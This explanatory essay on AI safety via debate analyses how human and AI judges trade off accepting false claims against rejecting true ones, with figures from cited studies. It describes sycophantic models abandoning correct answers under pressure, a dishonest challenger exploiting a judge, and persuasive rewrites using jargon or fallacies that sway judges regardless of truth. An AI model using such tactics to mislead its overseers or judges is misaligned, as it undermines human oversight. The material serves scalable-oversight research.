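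A wrongful rejection matters less when the rejected argument can still be revised or used. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that accepts its own olympiad proofs only if all 16 judgments of them are favourable. Requiring only 14 raised the share of wrong proofs it accepted from about 1 to 17 percent. The strict rule is workable because the system usually keeps a rejected correct proof as a candidate for revision and can still submit it if it accepts nothing else. In debate training, however, a wrongful rejection penalises the claimant for a right answer.

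### How many checks are too many

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when extra checks help and when they harm. In their model, a person questions an AI system about a claim and rejects it at the first failed check. Three numbers describe each check:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
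- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest system gives an answer good enough to pass.

In the worst case, a person who makes a mistake passes a false claim and fails a true one. If the three numbers stay the same, a false claim survives *n* checks with probability at most

[1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]^*n*

and a true claim survives them with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*. Both numbers fall as *n* grows, so each extra check makes the judge safer from false claims and harder on true ones. The checks don't have to be independent, but each bound must hold whatever happened in the earlier ones.

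In one of their examples, *q* is 0.2 and the system always answers adequately. The person is 98.5 percent reliable on the first check and loses 0.1 percentage points on each later one. The aim is to accept at most 10 percent of false claims and at least 80 percent of true ones, which only two to eleven checks achieve. After two checks, a false claim survives at most 4.5 percent of the time and a true one at least 97 percent. After eleven, a false claim survives about one time in 20 million and a true one about 80 percent of the time. The nine extra checks reduce a risk that was already low enough, but cause many more true claims to be rejected.

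Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the person stop as soon as the passed checks provide enough evidence to meet a threshold fixed in advance. In the example, that happens after two checks. A longer review also leaves the person less effort for each check. In their model of this effect, giving the person nine times as much total effort raises the longest acceptable review only from four checks to ten.

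In a debate, 1 − *q* corresponds to the selection rule's hit rate. A rule with a low hit rate needs more checks to catch a false claim, so it also rejects more true ones. The table applies the formulas to one-level debates with a judge who is 98.5 percent reliable, a claimant that always answers adequately, and the same 10 percent limit on false claims.

| How the challenger picks | Guaranteed hit rate | Checks needed | Sound arguments that survive |
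|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw, code release | 40% | 5 | at least 93% |
| Weighted draw, 66 of 99 papers | 26% | 8 | at least 89% |
| Code release, random a quarter of the time | 10% | 23 | at least 71% |
| Weighted draw, chain of 20 claims | 5% | 46 | at least 50% |

The third row describes a challenger that follows its suspicions three-quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues allow such mixtures but count only the random share towards the guarantee, because the suspicions might all be wrong. A challenger certain to have a 60 percent hit rate on every flawed argument would need only three checks, and at least 96 percent of sound arguments would survive, but no measured hit rate provides that certainty.

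### Claimants that give way

A sound argument can also lose because its claimant abandons it. Many witnesses in the cross-examination experiments abandoned correct answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early study by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which ten language models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?"

Such a question hints that the answer is wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of an argument from this social pressure. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4 percent, Llama-3.3-70B 75.8 percent and the small Llama-3.1-8B 97.3 percent. On average, longer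 arguments were hardly more effective than short ones. Telling GPT-5.1 that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised its rate to 30.4 percent. They turned off the models' reasoning modes, so models that reason before replying might keep their correct answers more often.

The effect of a challenge depends as much on the kind of challenge as on the model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models on short moral dilemmas and compared each reply to a challenge with a reply to the same conversation without the challenge. The table shows how many percentage points each challenge added to the share of changed verdicts.

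| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model's resistance to one kind of challenge barely predicts its resistance to the other. Both kinds had a larger effect, by nearly 40 percentage points, on dilemmas where the model's own repeated answers were divided. A challenger that attacks the step its opponent seems least sure of is therefore attacking the step the opponent will most easily give up, whether or not the step is false.

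Changing an answer is good if the answer was wrong, so Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to compare how often models gave up wrong answers and right ones. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It did this by redoing the calculation. Only 15 percent of its replies showed a new calculation without a challenge, compared with 70 to 91 percent under most of the polite challenges. When it recalculated, it usually ended up right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without showing a new calculation.

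Two much smaller models did worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They abandoned 42 and 43 percent of their right answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5 and 14 percent of their wrong ones. At the first model's rates, a model that began with 80 right answers out of 100 would end with 49.

Writing out the argument may help a claimant keep its answer when challenged. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a complete and correct derivation as its earlier answer, challenges raised the share of changed answers by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when it had only the result. But a derivation with one corrupted step also made the resulting wrong answer less likely to change when a user disputed it. On new problems, the benefit for right answers was unclear.

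Nobody had trained these models to win debates. A claimant trained to win would probably learn not to concede, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. The same weakness in an AI judge is a more lasting problem, because a dishonest challenger will always offer the judge an argument against a true claim.

### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

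| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant, while the other two could be due to chance. Among people who questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The people who saw a debate started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they still got 42 percent of the questions wrong. The larger AI models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate. Gemma's result is more worrying because the debate left it no more accurate than random guessing.

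When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among AI judges had mixed results. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, those rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Asking several judges about the same step therefore offers less protection if they are copies of one model or if they confer first.

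Presentation can also change a verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression, but kept the facts of the story the same. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show that any one technique worked by itself. The effect of an average rewrite may also be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, though training selects for persuasive arguments in much the same way.

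A challenge can also discourage a judge from doing its own checking. This happened in the two pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* where debate didn't help. In both, the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying answers. Reviewers looked at a sample of the judge's correct verdicts in one of these pairings and found that it had worked through the problem for itself in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. In the rest, the judge tended to treat the critic's objection as testimony and summarise it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer could measure both the critic's advantage over the judge and how often the judge does its own checking.

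In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. One likely reason is that the critic could agree with the claimant. Requiring an objection every time can do harm, since the prover-verifier system of Sedoc and colleagues withheld more of the right answers when it had challenged them at least once.

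### Claims that the judge can't settle

A claim can be a poor choice to challenge if the judge can't tell whether it is true, even if it is false or the answer depends on it. The code release shows how quickly such a claim loses its value. Suppose again that claim 1 is 95 percent likely to be true and each test report is 70 percent likely to be correct. Checking claim 1 would then add 5 percentage points to the accuracy of a judge that never made mistakes, and checking a report would add 2.

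Now suppose the judge is wrong about claim 1 one time in five because it is hard to trace what the change affects. Most "false" verdicts on claim 1 are then mistakes, because the claim is rarely false. After such a verdict, the release is still 65 percent likely to be safe, so a sensible judge would accept it anyway and the check is worth nothing. The check loses all its value once the judge's error rate reaches about 8.5 percent. Checking a test report is still worth 1.5 points if the judge can rerun the test with only a 1 percent chance of error.

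The one-flaw standard makes this worse, because the judge has to reject the release whenever a claim fails its check. If one in five checks gave the wrong result, checking claim 1 in each of 100,000 releases would lead the judge to reject 8,104 unsafe releases and 14,896 safe ones. The judge would make fewer mistakes by accepting every release without a check.

Claims are much harder to settle in some subjects than in others. In tests by Nikeghbal and colleagues, an argument for a wrong option overturned 21 percent of correct answers in elementary mathematics, 75 percent in professional law and 81 percent in moral disputes. An AI judge might therefore be reliable on a calculation in a contract but easily misled about whether the contract is fair.

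A selection rule can require the challenger to show that its objection is checkable. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in a contest between AI models on mathematics questions. A critic must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample or a specific faulty step, that the judge can check within a fixed budget by reading only part of the answer. The judge can uphold the objection, reject it or declare it unresolved, in which case neither side wins.

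Other models vote on each objection, and if they disagree, a person decides. When Marro and colleagues replaced the people with weak models such as GPT-3.5, the ranking of the contestants hardly changed. This suggests that a judge much weaker than the debaters can settle narrow mathematical claims, though a ranking can stay the same even when many individual decisions are wrong. The result also provides little evidence about subjects in which errors can't be demonstrated briefly.

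Leaving a dispute unresolved avoids a guess, but it gives a dishonest claimant a reason to write false claims that nobody can settle. Marro and colleagues therefore let a critic win by showing that an important step is too vague or unexplained to check within the budget. An honest claimant can also lose this way if a true step takes a long time to explain, and a critic may abuse the rule by complaining about gaps that any competent reader could fill. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) limits such complaints by telling its AI referee to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it by standard methods.

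The judge's confidence can help identify disputes that should stay unresolved. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who had seen a debate were right 61 percent of the time overall and 75 percent when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28 percent of verdicts met that standard, so a developer who applied it would have to set aside most debates.

### Whether more recursion helps

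Defenders of recursive debate can reply that debaters should break a claim down further if it is too hard for the judge. The code-review dispute ended this way, with a version number anyone could look up. If the challenger can recognise the false sub-claim at every level, an extra level helps whenever it makes the judge's task easier.

With a random draw, each level requires extra repetitions, which also give the judge more chances to reject a sound argument. Suppose the judge misjudges 10 percent of the claims in the code release, and the claimant could break each claim down again using the same combining rule. The table shows the results when at most 10 percent of false answers may survive.

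| Levels | Judge's error rate | Debates needed | Sound arguments that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6 | at least 53% |
| 2 | 5% | 14 | at least 49% |
| 2 | 2% | 14 | at least 75% |

The second level is worth adding only if it cuts the judge's error rate by a factor of about 2.5, which is the sensitivity of the step, so halving the error rate isn't enough. For a chain of 20 claims, the factor would be about 20.

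Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off when one person has a fixed amount of effort available. In their example, an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. The person can redo the whole multiplication or run five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the tasks are as demanding as they assume, redoing the multiplication could let through 6.2 percent of wrong results, more than the 5 percent they allow, while the five tests let through at most 3.3 percent. But the tests are guaranteed to accept only 91.1 percent of right results, compared with 93.8 percent for redoing the multiplication. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet their targets for both wrong and right results, accepting at least 96.6 percent of right ones.

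Errors seem easier to find in smaller pieces of a proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports the best results from a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. But a sound proof must pass all seven checks. If each check wrongly rejected a sound proof 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 30 percent of sound proofs would be rejected.

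Breaking an argument into pieces can also remove context the judge needs. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tries to limit this problem when it checks a rewritten proof piece by piece. Before accepting an objection that reasoning is missing, an AI referee looks for that reasoning in the original proof. It can dismiss the objection only by quoting the passage.

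The benefit of working in steps may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together, one step at a time, instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The researchers think the stronger judges learned something from the conflict itself.

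More recursion helps least when the dispute is about a judgement, such as whether a contract clause is fair. The claimant can break this question down into what the clause requires, what each party knew and what is usual in the trade, and the judge may be able to settle all three. But the debaters can still disagree about whether those facts make the clause fair, and that may be no easier to settle than the original question.
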